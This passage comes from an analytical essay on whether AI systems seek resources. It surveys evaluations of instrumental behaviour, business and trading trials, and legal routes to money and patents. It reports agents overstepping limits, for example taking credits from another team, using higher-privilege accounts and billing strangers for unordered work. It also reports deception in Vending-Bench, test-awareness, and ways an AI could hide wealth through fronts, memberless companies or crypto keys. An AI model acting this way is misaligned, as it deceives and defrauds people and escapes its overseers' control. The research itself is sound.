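Several controlled tests use InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios that Yufei He and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025). The scenarios cover avoiding shutdown, breaking into computer systems, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception. A second model judges whether each answer shows instrumental reasoning. None of the six categories is simply about gathering money or other resources, so the scores are only indirect evidence of whether models seek them.

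The scores also depend heavily on instructions. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, tested versions of Qwen3 with one of two instructions added to each scenario. The first encouraged the model to preserve its ability to finish the job, and the second forbade deception, resistance to shutdown and similar behaviour. The larger model trained to follow instructions gave instrumental answers 81.7 per cent of the time with the first instruction and 2.8 per cent with the second. The version without that training did so 60.0 and 25.4 per cent of the time.

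A sentence or two can nearly remove the behaviour, which is reassuring, but Hoscilowicz points out that a careless or hostile user can bring it out just as easily. An ordinary instruction to get the job done whatever happens may resemble the instructions that bring it out more than its writer realises.

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used the same scenarios to test whether reinforcement learning makes models more prone to such answers. They tested 16 saved versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, from successive stages of its training. The rate of such answers was 25.0 per cent after the model had learned from example answers and 38.2 per cent after it had learned from comparisons between better and worse ones. It rose to 46.1 per cent early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8 per cent by the end. The rate for a larger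 version of the model also fell overall, from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent.

The fall in the score is better supported than the rise. A second model that judged the same answers agreed with the first on 88 per cent of them for the final version, but on only 55 per cent for the version with the highest score. Alparslan and colleagues also caution that a high score doesn't show that the tested model has a corresponding internal goal.

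The result counts against the simple view that more reinforcement learning always means more instrumental behaviour. It is weaker evidence about the kind of training that worries people most. *Power-seeking agents will likely be developed* argues that today's models still largely imitate text, which limits power-seeking, and that reinforcement learning on long tasks will turn them into systems that choose actions for their consequences. OLMo's training doesn't test this prediction, because it rewarded answers that a program could check, as in mathematics and coding.

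### What agents do when a shortcut is available

A model may propose one thing in a written answer and do another with real tools. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven ordinary office-style jobs on a simulated computer, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut. In one job, a cloud service was about to slow down because its budget had run short, and the agent could take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent could submit a computing job through an account with higher privileges than its own.

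The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models from Google accounted for about two thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. The researchers also changed the situation in controlled ways:

| Change | Effect on the rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Blocking the approved procedure | +15.7 |
| Permitting the shortcut | +6.2 |
| Making the policy vague | +4.8 |
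| Describing the task as critical | 0.0 |
| Adding existential stakes to a critical task | −0.5 |
| Making a permitted shortcut useless | −7.6 |

The last row is the best evidence here that agents take such shortcuts because they are useful, since only the usefulness changed and permission stayed the same. The first row suggests they mostly do this when they are stuck. The researchers found that agents had usually tried the approved procedure first. In one run where safe measures still left the service 500 credits short, the model GLM-5.1 transferred exactly 500 from another team. GPT-5.5, facing the same obstacle, reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, 13 of 18 blocked runs ended in a shortcut, compared with only 4 of 18 when the agent had an approved way to report the problem.

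*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) came closer to testing for open-ended acquisition, because it counted only behaviour that went beyond what the task needed. Seven models worked as system administrators, doing ten tasks in a row per conversation and 2,800 in total. An AI judge flagged 51 of these tasks for power-seeking, and human reviewers upheld 40. The corrected rates ranged from 0 to 5.6 per cent across models. Acquiring unneeded resources was scored separately and averaged 0.9 per cent before the correction.

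Even these low figures include some plain errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate partly because it sometimes started on later tasks when it had seen only their names. But power-seeking was much more common on longer tasks, at 8.7 per cent for those needing 16 to 20 steps compared with 1.0 per cent for those needing five or fewer. Azarm and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks may be too short for instrumental convergence to appear and call for tests that last days or weeks.

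The Hugging Face incident gives some support to that concern. In *Instrumental Choices*, published in May 2026, GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in any of its 168 runs. Two months later, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model from the same company took part in a multi-day attack. The comparison is loose because those agents were newer, had fewer safeguards and could help one another. But a low rate of shortcuts in short tests doesn't rule out a higher rate in long ones.

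### What evidence of open-ended acquisition would look like

An agent taking a resource during one task is weak evidence for the larger argument, because training that rewarded finishing tasks is a simpler explanation. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that such evidence doesn't establish convergence across final goals. The task also limits how much the agent needs. GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and took 500. Taking 5,000 and saving the rest would have been much stronger evidence.

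This suggests a measurement. Let *n* be the amount of a resource that a task requires and *q* the amount the agent takes. If acquisition is task-bound, *q* should follow *n* and fall to about zero when the agent already has enough. If it is open-ended, *q* should stay well above *n* even then. To show this convincingly, an experiment would need several features that the existing ones lack or have only in part:

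- Agents with unrelated final goals in the same environment, including some goals for which the resource is no help.
- Tasks that agents can complete without taking anything, with much more available than they need.
- A series of tasks over days or weeks, with a memory that lasts between them, to show whether agents keep what they took, protect it and later use it for something else.
- A version in which the resource looks the same but buys nothing. An agent that still hoards it is probably acting out of habit or imitation.

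The third condition also matters because of how developers train agents. Training usually consists of separate episodes, each with its own score, and an agent that cares only about the current episode has no use for anything that outlasts it. Anders and Alex, in *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, suggest that models may start out caring about more than the current episode. The text they learn from often treats an AI as one entity with one name, so early in reinforcement learning a model might pursue rewards for every copy of itself. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents risked their own tasks to help others, which would fit this idea, though they may have expected help in return.

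Longer tasks also make the distinction less important. An agent running a company for a year would have reason to want money, suppliers and computing power for its task throughout that year. It could do great harm by misjudging how much it was entitled to take, even if it had no wish to keep any of it afterward.

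## How an AI could earn, trade and hold money

Money is the most flexible item on Carlsmith's list of resources, because whoever has it can rent chips, hire people and buy companies. An AI that wanted a lot of money would need starting capital and a way to earn more. It might then multiply its earnings by trading, and it would have to stop other people from taking them.

### The Omega team's fortune

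The physicist Max Tegmark wrote the fullest account of the commercial route in the opening of his book *Life 3.0* (2017). In his story, the Omega team, a secretive group inside a technology company, builds an AI called Prometheus that is very good at designing other AI systems. The team keeps Prometheus off the internet and needs money for more computing power. It starts with Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small sums for small online jobs. Prometheus writes simple programs to do the jobs, and renting computers to run the programs costs less than the jobs pay. The team doubles its money every eight hours until it is earning about a million dollars a day, when the supply of jobs runs short and earning more would attract attention.

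Prometheus then makes animated films and series, which the team sells online, pretending that an ordinary studio made them. The team uses the profits to set up front companies around the world, whose engineers build products from Prometheus's designs without knowing their source. The team later gains news channels and political influence, and by the end it effectively runs the world.

In Tegmark's story, the team earns money easily partly because nobody else has a system like Prometheus. If anyone could rent one, competition would push the pay for its jobs down towards the cost of running it. The team members are also people, so they can sign contracts, open accounts and appear in public as the owners of a studio. The story is therefore mostly about how an AI could make its owners rich. An AI acting against its owners' wishes would have to find other people to do what the team does, or manage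 without them.

Starting capital is probably the smallest obstacle, because a business can start with very little. An AI's owners may provide it, as they did in all the trials below. An AI might also steal money, mine cryptocurrency (as ROME did with chips meant for training), or ask for money. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on the social network X. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, looked after the money.

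### A simulated shop and a real café

The best evidence that models can turn a little money into more is a simulation. *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI agents run businesses, gives a model $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. The model looks for suppliers, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and the test ends early if the model misses more than ten daily payments in a row. The score is the bank balance at the end.

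By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached an average of $15,514.70, about 31 times its starting money. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken it by mid-November with $16,484.21, as the Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Such sums would also cover the cost of the models' own computation. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the cost of a simulated year at $810 for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol, which made almost as much money.

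Competition reduced these profits. Andon Labs also had GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 run machines at the same location, and all three ended with less than when they had worked alone:

| Model | Alone | Competing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

Some of the money came from dishonesty. Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous one had charged the lower figures. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Claude Opus 5, the model before Opus 5.5, proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its competitive games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or had clearly made the number up, which excludes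 slips of memory.

Andon Labs has also let agents run real shops. In 2026 it signed the lease on a café in Stockholm and handed the business to an agent named Mona. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), Mona advertised jobs, interviewed applicants, hired two baristas and managed them through Slack. The café took in 44,000 Swedish kronor (about $4,659) before expenses in its first two weeks. More than a quarter of that came from two unusual deals, in which a customer paid $952 to give away 300 coffees and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. The novelty of an AI café may have helped attract these deals.

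Mona also missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times, which led to expensive emergency orders. It ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove to cook them on, and it wrote to city officials under the names of two employees. Still, a program with a lease and a budget hired workers within days in the ordinary way, by advertising jobs and paying wages.

### Real businesses that had to find their own customers

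The café had a location where people could walk in. Three other trials in 2026 gave agents money and tools but left them to find customers online:

| Trial | Agents | Starting money | Length | Revenue | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck Labs, existing phone app | 1 | $350 | 24 hours | No new revenue | $447 |
| Bottleneck Labs, new businesses | 7 | $2,100 | 72 hours | $0 | About $3,160, including $2,800 for running the models |
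| Andon Labs, new businesses | 15 | $15,000 | 77 hours | $825.91 | $2,742, excluding the cost of running the models |

Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes an agent called Saul, which had a working iPhone app to promote and spent most of the day looking for somewhere to advertise it. Bot detectors kept Saul off websites such as Reddit, and login errors kept it from buying advertisements from Apple and Meta. It got round one block by asking the founder of a patients' forum to post a message for it, and he agreed. Towards the end it bought a $99.50 campaign that offered testers an incentive to pay for the app, so in effect it was paying for its own sales. The app had 61 users at the start and 66 at the end.

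In the larger trial, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), each agent had $300, a computer, a bank account and instructions to make as much money as possible. The agents sent 2,797 emails but attracted only 11 genuine visitors and no customers. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 addresses of job seekers from a public forum and sent so many messages that one recipient started a thread to complain. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 ran into limits on its outgoing email and found that the payment company Stripe would email invoices for it. It then billed strangers $12,350 for work they had never ordered. The researchers stopped the run and cancelled the invoices. Other agents stopped early, and one was inactive for more than 40 hours.

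In Andon Labs' trial, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece on 30 November 2026. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), every business had an American bank account with a debit card, a way to take payments through Stripe, a browser, an email address, website hosting and the option of creating sub-agents. The agents weren't allowed to send unsolicited messages. They had to deliver within 24 hours, offer easy refunds and sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

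All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, although it made no sales. It spent an average of only $65 per business on advertising, refused to agree to websites' terms of service for any of them, and read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned paying customers away. Andon Labs said Astra had worked out that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy but, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), added that this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales and lost an average of $203. Gemini 4 Neon sold one item for $128 and lost $256 per business.

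In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Fable's highest-revenue business printed funeral programmes at short notice. It took in $338 from two customers but lost $503, the largest loss of any business in the trial, so it must have spent about $841. Across its five businesses, Fable spent about $156 per sale and received about $63.

All 12 sales came through Google's advertisements. About 1.7 per cent of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical human-run business. If Fable had matched that rate with the same clicks, and the extra customers had cost nothing to serve, its revenue would have risen from $698 to about $1,640. Its costs were about $1,710, so it would have almost broken even, leaving aside the cost of running the model. This fits what Faisal says Andon Labs concluded, that such models can't yet run a profitable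 business on their own but are getting close.

### Why the simulated profit has not carried over

A formula determines how many customers come to the simulated vending machine, based on the season, the weather, the day of the week and the price. The model therefore doesn't have to find customers and only has to buy cheaply and stock the right products. In the real trials, finding buyers accounted for most of the work and most of the cost.

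The simulation also gives the model a tool for everything it needs to do. Saul, by contrast, created a virtual payment card but couldn't read its security code. It then tried another card, whose login had expired, and a bank transfer, for which it had no password. Some of these failures came from the researchers' mistakes in setting up the trial. But the websites used bot detectors deliberately, and an AI trying to earn money on its own would keep running into them.

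Simulated suppliers can't warn each other about a customer who lies, but the people who received Grok's spam complained in public within days. Dishonesty that raises an AI's score in the simulation could therefore lose it business in the real world.

The models rank differently in the two kinds of test. Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in the simulation, with $9,628.48, but it was the one model that sold steadily to real people. According to 新智元, it suspected throughout that it was being tested, and it remembered from the test's published description that each product had a reference price and a fixed sensitivity to price changes. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap, placed only small orders, and paid about 40 per cent more than it needed to for goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the low score.

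A 77-hour trial is too short to show that an AI would fail as a business owner. Most new businesses lose money at first because they pay for advertising before they have reviews, repeat customers or a place in search results. A person with $1,000, the same rules and the same three days might well have lost money too. The ranking also favored whichever model spent least, and the days before Christmas are an unusual time to judge demand. The trial is evidence against current models getting rich very quickly. At the Omega team's rate of doubling, $1,000 would have become about $790,000 in 77 hours, whereas the average business in the trial lost $183.

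An AI could also sell its labour instead of running a firm. Customers already pay billions of dollars a year for work that models do, but the money goes to the companies that own the models. A model selling work on its own account would compete with copies of itself that its developer rents out cheaply. Models' work is also uneven in quality. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

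### Multiplying money by trading

Trading seems like the natural way for an AI to earn money, since it needs no customers, premises or staff. Models are already useful for the analysis behind it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.47 per cent on Vals AI's *Finance Agent*, which tests the research that financial analysts do. But accurate research on a company may not make money from its shares, because the price may already reflect the findings. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) describes a harder benchmark that includes quantitative trading, on which the best model scored only 12 per cent across all eleven fields combined.

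The best-known trading contest for AI models using real money is Alpha Arena, which the research company Nof1 ran for about 17 days in October and November 2025. Six models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency derivatives without human help. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22 per cent and a DeepSeek model about 5 per cent. The other four lost between about 31 and 63 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-5 came last. In a second season, the models traded US shares, and only an experimental version of Grok made an overall profit. All of these models are now more than a year old.

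The results of contests like this mostly reflect luck. Investors often judge a trader by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the returns typically vary from year to year. Because luck averages out slowly, a trader with a Sharpe ratio of *S* needs about (2/*S*)² years before the results stand clearly above what chance could produce. That is four years for a ratio of 1, which most fund managers would be pleased with, and one year for a ratio of 2. A model would need a ratio of more than 9 to meet the same standard in 17 days. Qwen's win is therefore very little evidence of skill, and GPT-5 may have had some skill despite its loss.

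A model that could predict share prices would still face competition from other traders. Buying an underpriced share pushes its price up, whether the model or another trader buys it, and this reduces the profit left to make. In a 2016 study, the economists David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 patterns that academics had found in share returns. The profit from trading on them was 58 per cent lower after publication than in the original data. It was already 26 per cent lower between the end of the original data and publication, probably because some of the patterns were partly flukes. Traders who had read the papers presumably caused much of the remaining fall.

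Publicly available models also give no lasting advantage, because hedge funds can rent the same ones. If GPT-6.2 Astra can spot something in a company's accounts, thousands of other users can ask it to do so on the same morning. A lasting advantage would require information or a model that nobody else has, like the model the Omega team has in Tegmark's story.

Large orders also move prices against the person who places them. Traders estimate this with a rule of thumb that fits many markets fairly well:

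price move ≈ *Y* × σ × √(*Q* / *V*)

Here *Q* is the size of the order, *V* is the usual daily trading volume, σ is the daily volatility (the typical size of a day's price change), and *Y* is a constant that is usually close to 1. If a share has a daily volatility of 2 per cent and *Y* is 1, an order for 6.25 per cent of a day's volume moves the price by about 0.5 per cent, because the square root of 0.0625 is 0.25. A trader who expected the share to rise by 0.5 per cent would lose the whole expected gain to the order's own effect on the price.

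This is a simplification, because it assumes the trader pays the final price for the entire order. The early part of the order is cheaper, and under the rule the average extra cost is two thirds of the full move, or 0.33 per cent, which leaves a gain of 0.17 per cent. For a share with a daily volume of $1 billion, the order is worth $62.5 million and the gain is about $104,000. A larger order would earn less in total, because each additional share would cost more than it was worth. If the trader then has to sell in a hurry and pays the same cost again, the gain turns into a loss of similar size. Spreading the order over several days hardly helps under this rule, because the higher volatility over a longer period cancels the benefit of the extra volume.

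The limit applies to each opportunity, so a system could find many small ones in many markets at once. Renaissance Technologies, an American hedge fund firm, has done this with computers for decades. Its Medallion fund earned about 66 per cent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, according to Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), and made more than $100 billion in trading profits. The fund could not keep compounding at that rate because its methods didn't work as well with larger sums, so the firm kept it to about $10 billion and paid the profits out.

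The Medallion fund shows that better prediction can make a fund's owners extremely rich even against strong competition. An AI that matched it would have plenty of money for computing power, staff and lobbying, but it would not control finance. The world's listed companies are together worth more than $100 trillion, and a trader who profits by predicting prices needs other people to keep setting them.

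### Who may own the money

To keep what it earned, an AI would need a legal claim to the money or practical control of it. As of late 2026, the major legal systems don't treat AI systems as persons, so an AI can't own property or make a contract in its own name. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that expressly deny AI personhood. American banks must collect a name, a date of birth, an address and an identification number from anyone who opens a personal account. When the customer is a company, the bank must generally also identify a person who controls it and anyone who owns 25 per cent or more.

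Whether an AI can sign up for a service can depend on whether it is willing to enter false information. In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Gemini 4 Neon twice invented a date of birth to complete a sign-up, while Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false one. A false date may get an agent past a website that doesn't check it, but is less likely to work at a bank that requires a passport.

An AI could get round the problem of ownership by using a company, since the law already lets companies own things. *Human Indignity* (Yampolskiy, 2018) describes a method devised by the law professor Shawn Bayern. A person sets up a limited liability company with themselves as its only member, adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides, and then withdraws. If the method works, the company survives without members and can own property, sign contracts and hire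 lawyers on the program's instructions. It could also form further companies and put other programs in charge of them.

Lawyers disagree about whether Bayern's method would work. The model law that many American states have followed dissolves a company that has had no members for 90 consecutive days, and it is unclear how far careful drafting can avoid that. A company with no human behind it would also have trouble opening a bank account, because the bank would ask who controls it. Even if the method gave a program the right to own money, the program might therefore struggle to find somewhere to keep it.

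Yampolskiy also draws on another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, to explain why such companies would be dangerous. In some places a person can form one in an hour for as little as $70, so a program could spread copies across several countries. If a court seized the assets of one, the others could carry on. The threat of prison would not deter them, because no human controls them. Yampolskiy adds that a company could create a subsidiary to break the law and then close it. He also expects such companies to turn wealth into political power through donations, and warns that companies that last long enough could become enormously rich from compound interest alone.

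LoPucki goes too far when he writes that such entities can't be punished or terminated and are mostly beyond law enforcement. Courts fine companies, freeze their accounts and dissolve them, and they can sometimes recover money that a company has moved to a related one to keep it from creditors. A program that needs money to pursue another goal has a strong reason to avoid losing it. His worry about copies in several countries is harder to dismiss, because money can move between accounts faster than a court order can take effect abroad.

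An AI could avoid most of these difficulties by using a person or an ordinary company as a front, as the Omega team does. It might pay someone to act as director, or work through a business whose owner is happy with the income and asks few questions. American companies have been easier to use as fronts since March 2025, when the Treasury stopped requiring them to report their real owners to the federal government. But the front legally owns everything. If the director keeps the money, the AI can't sue, and it may not be able to complain without revealing itself. It could try to keep the director loyal with threats or the promise of more money, and it could spread its money among several fronts so that one betrayal wouldn't ruin it.

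### Cryptocurrency, agent payments and frozen accounts

An AI could hold cryptocurrency without a person or company acting as a front, because cryptocurrency doesn't need a legal owner. Anyone who knows the private key, a long secret number, can move the coins, and creating a key requires no name, bank or permission. An AI could hold bitcoin as securely as a person, as long as nobody with access to its computer copied the key.

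Spending large amounts is harder. The main exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into dollars check their customers' identities, and anyone can follow coins from one address to the next in the public record. Thieves who stole about 120,000 bitcoins from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016 still had most of them in 2022, when American investigators found the keys in an online storage account and seized coins worth $3.6 billion. Many people and programs use stablecoins instead, which an issuer promises to exchange for a dollar each, but the main issuers can freeze them at any address.

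The power to freeze funds also has limits. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Two months later Bybit's chief executive said that investigators could still trace more than two thirds of the money but only about 4 per cent was frozen. So a capable thief can keep a large sum out of reach for some time. But these hackers had a state to protect them and a network of people to launder the proceeds. An AI would have to find both, and the computers it ran on would be in some state's territory.

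Companies are making it much easier for agents to handle money with permission. The agents in Bottleneck Labs' trials had accounts that they could operate through software, and Saul had access to a virtual Visa card made for AI agents. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, the user signs a digital mandate that states what an agent may buy. This ties each payment to a responsible person and lets a shop check who authorised it. Coinbase's x402, from the same year, lets a program pay for an online service directly in stablecoins without opening an account there. It needs only a funded wallet, so it works equally well for an agent with no owner.

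As of December 2026, an agent can operate a bank account, a card and a payment service, but a person or company normally owns them and can take them away. For example, Bottleneck Labs cancelled Qwen's invoices and disabled the email accounts because recipients had complained. An agent that managed a company's money and earned a good return would not draw complaints, as theft and spam quickly do, so its owners would have little reason to look closely at the suppliers it chose or the investments it made. It could direct a great deal of spending without owning any of the money.

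## Inventions, patents and secret knowledge as sources of power

Any number of people can use the same invention, so an AI that found a cheaper way to make batteries would gain little if every battery company copied it a week later. To get power from an invention, its holder has to keep others from using it freely, either by patenting it or by keeping the method secret. The holder can then sell the invention, license it for a fee, or refuse to share it and undercut competitors.

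An AI might be much better than people at inventing and still need patent offices, courts, factories and customers after inventing something. It could do without most of them only if it could use the invention by itself.

### What a patent gives and what it costs

A patent lets its holder ask a court to stop other people from making, using or selling an invention, even if they came up with it independently. It usually lasts up to 20 years from the application date and applies only in the territory it was granted for, so an American patent can't stop a factory in Brazil from selling to Brazilians. It also doesn't give the holder a right to use the invention. A company that patents an improvement to somebody else's patented battery needs that person's permission to sell the improved version.

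In return for a patent, the applicant must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. Patent offices normally publish the description 18 months after the application, and the American office takes more than two years on average to reach a decision. In 2025 the American office charged a large company about $2,000 to file and examine an application, and roughly $14,000 in renewal fees over a patent's full life. Lawyers cost more than these fees, and an infringement lawsuit can cost each side millions of dollars.

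AI is already making patent applications easier to write. According to Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*, current and former lawyers at Google and Meta said experienced attorneys often preferred AI-drafted patents in blind tests. But an AI that filed thousands of applications would still have to wait for examiners to read them, and its filings would lengthen the queue.

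A granted patent may also give less control than its holder expects. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2006, American courts have not automatically ordered infringers to stop, and some let them continue if they pay. The American government can use any patented invention without permission, and the holder can only sue it for reasonable compensation. An AI that wanted to use patents to keep a technology from a state would have to rely on that state's own courts.

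Patents are more useful for putting pressure on companies. *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation* (Quinn, 2026) reported in September that Many Worlds 2T Innovations had sued OpenAI over five AI patents. Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents* describes a similar suit against Anthropic by a Texas technology company over attention, the method a model uses to work out which parts of a text are relevant to each other. A patent holder can bring such a case without being able to build a rival model.

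### Why an AI might prefer secrecy

The law also protects trade secrets, which are pieces of information that are valuable because others don't know them and that the holder has taken reasonable care to hide. The two kinds of protection differ in ways that matter for an AI:

| | Patent | Trade secret |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the holder can stop | Anyone, including independent inventors | Only people who got the secret improperly |
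| How long it lasts | Up to about 20 years | Until others find out |
| What rivals learn | How to make the invention | Nothing, if the secret holds |
| When it starts | When the office grants it, often after two years or more | Immediately |
| Which people it requires | A human inventor, and a person or company as owner | None to keep the secret; a person or company to sue over it |

Suppose an AI improves a product every six months. It is selling the fourth version by the time the US patent office publishes the AI's first patent application, and the fifth by the time the office decides. The patent might still be valuable if the later versions all used the same basic idea. Otherwise it protects a version the AI no longer sells, while the published description has helped rivals catch up.

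Rivals can freely use a published invention wherever the holder has no patent. Where there is a patent, they can look for a variant it doesn't cover, and AI makes this search much cheaper. Drug companies depend heavily on patents, and Quinn (2026) warns in *The Patent Disclosure Trap* that AI could weaken the economic foundation of drug discovery even as it helps to produce new medicines.

Human companies often prefer secrecy too. In a 1994 survey of 1,478 American industrial laboratories, the economists Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh found that manufacturers in most industries relied more on secrecy and on being first to market than on patents.

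Secrecy gives little protection to products that competitors can buy and take apart, which the law generally allows. It also does little to protect a drug, because regulators and doctors have to know what is in it. It works much better for a manufacturing process, a trading strategy or software that runs only on its owner's computers. An AI that discovered a cheaper way to train AI models could use it without needing customers or courts, and outsiders might see only that its abilities were improving.

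An AI could also publish an invention to keep rivals from gaining exclusive use of it. Patents are available only for new inventions, so a public description generally prevents anyone else from patenting the same thing later. Publishing costs almost nothing and requires no legal owner, but it would not give the AI exclusive use either.

### The law on AI inventors

The American computer scientist Stephen Thaler has spent years testing whether an AI can be an inventor. In 2018 he applied for two British patents. He said that a machine called DABUS had invented both devices, and that he was entitled to the patents because he owned the machine.

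In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), the UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments. It held that an inventor must be a human being, and that anyone else who wants the patent must get the right to it through the inventor. Thaler had relied on the doctrine of accession, under which the owner of a cow also owns its calf, but the court held that the doctrine does not cover inventions because they are not tangible property. The court did not decide whether the law should allow patents on what machines invent by themselves.

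American judges had already ruled against Thaler in August 2022 (Justia, *Thaler v. Vidal*, 2022), because the Patent Act calls an inventor an "individual". A "person" in law can be a company, so the court took "individual" to mean something narrower, a human being (Foley, 2022). The ruling left open whether an AI can contribute to the conception of an invention (Inside Global Tech, 2022).

*Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions* (Singh, Sareen and Joshi, 2026) reports that the United States, the European Union and India also require human inventors. South Africa granted a patent naming DABUS in 2021, but its patent office doesn't check whether an invention meets the requirements for a patent. As a compromise, Germany's highest civil court allowed Thaler in 2024 to name himself as the inventor and add that he had prompted DABUS to produce the invention. Thaler has also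 lost a parallel American copyright case, which the Supreme Court declined to hear on 2 March 2026, according to *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright* (Mills, 2026).

The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025) compares AI systems to laboratory equipment. They may generate ideas, but only a human who conceived the invention can be its inventor. Conceiving it means having "a specific, settled idea, a particular solution to the problem at hand", clear enough that building it would take only ordinary skill. A general goal or a research plan is not enough. The guidance replaced a February 2024 version that judged people working with AI by a test designed for joint inventors. The office now says this test makes no sense when only one of the partners is a person.

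Lawyers differ on how much a person must do to count as the inventor. An analysis on Mondaq suggests that recognising a valuable result among an AI's outputs, or writing an insightful prompt, may now be enough. The law firm Nixon Peabody is more cautious, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 in *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026). In the firm's view, a researcher who gives an AI the genetic data of particular cancer patients and asks for genes that meet stated conditions is probably using the AI as a tool. One who asks it to find every possible therapy in all the cancer data would have to show further creative work afterwards. The firm also warns that the guidance doesn't bind courts, and that a single claim without a human inventor could invalidate a whole patent, including the parts that people did invent.

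It would still be fairly easy to get a patent dishonestly. The patent office presumes that the inventors named on an application are the real ones, so a person could sign for an AI's invention and might never be questioned. The owner risks exposure by suing somebody, because the defendant's lawyers can demand the records, including the prompts. Such a patent is therefore least reliable when a lot of money depends on it. Atamewan (2026), in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, argues that doubt about who invented something is a separate risk that should affect the price of AI-assisted inventions.

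A power-seeking AI would need a human willing to be named as the inventor, and usually a company to own the patent and act on the AI's instructions. Whoever legally controlled the company could sell the patent or keep the income, as could happen with the fronts that might hold an AI's money. *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts, as companies can. An AI with those rights could buy patents but, like a company, still couldn't be an inventor.

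Nobody can validly patent an invention that no human conceived. This makes it harder for an AI to build up a portfolio of patents, but it also encourages secrecy, because the invention's owner gets no patent in return for describing it publicly. Nixon Peabody advises companies to consider keeping such inventions as trade secrets. If they do, the public will know less about what the most inventive systems can do.

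### What AI has discovered by itself

The best evidence that AI can make important discoveries with little human help comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a large set of results from an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 722 papers on 372 open problems, selected from about 4,000 that the company had given to the model. The model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. For 42 per cent, OpenAI included a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen.

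People chose the problems but seem to have done little after that. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. Leech and his co-authors very roughly estimate the cost of that computation at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the cost per published result rises to between $1,100 and $10,800, which is still far less than a mathematician's salary for the months or years that such problems usually take.

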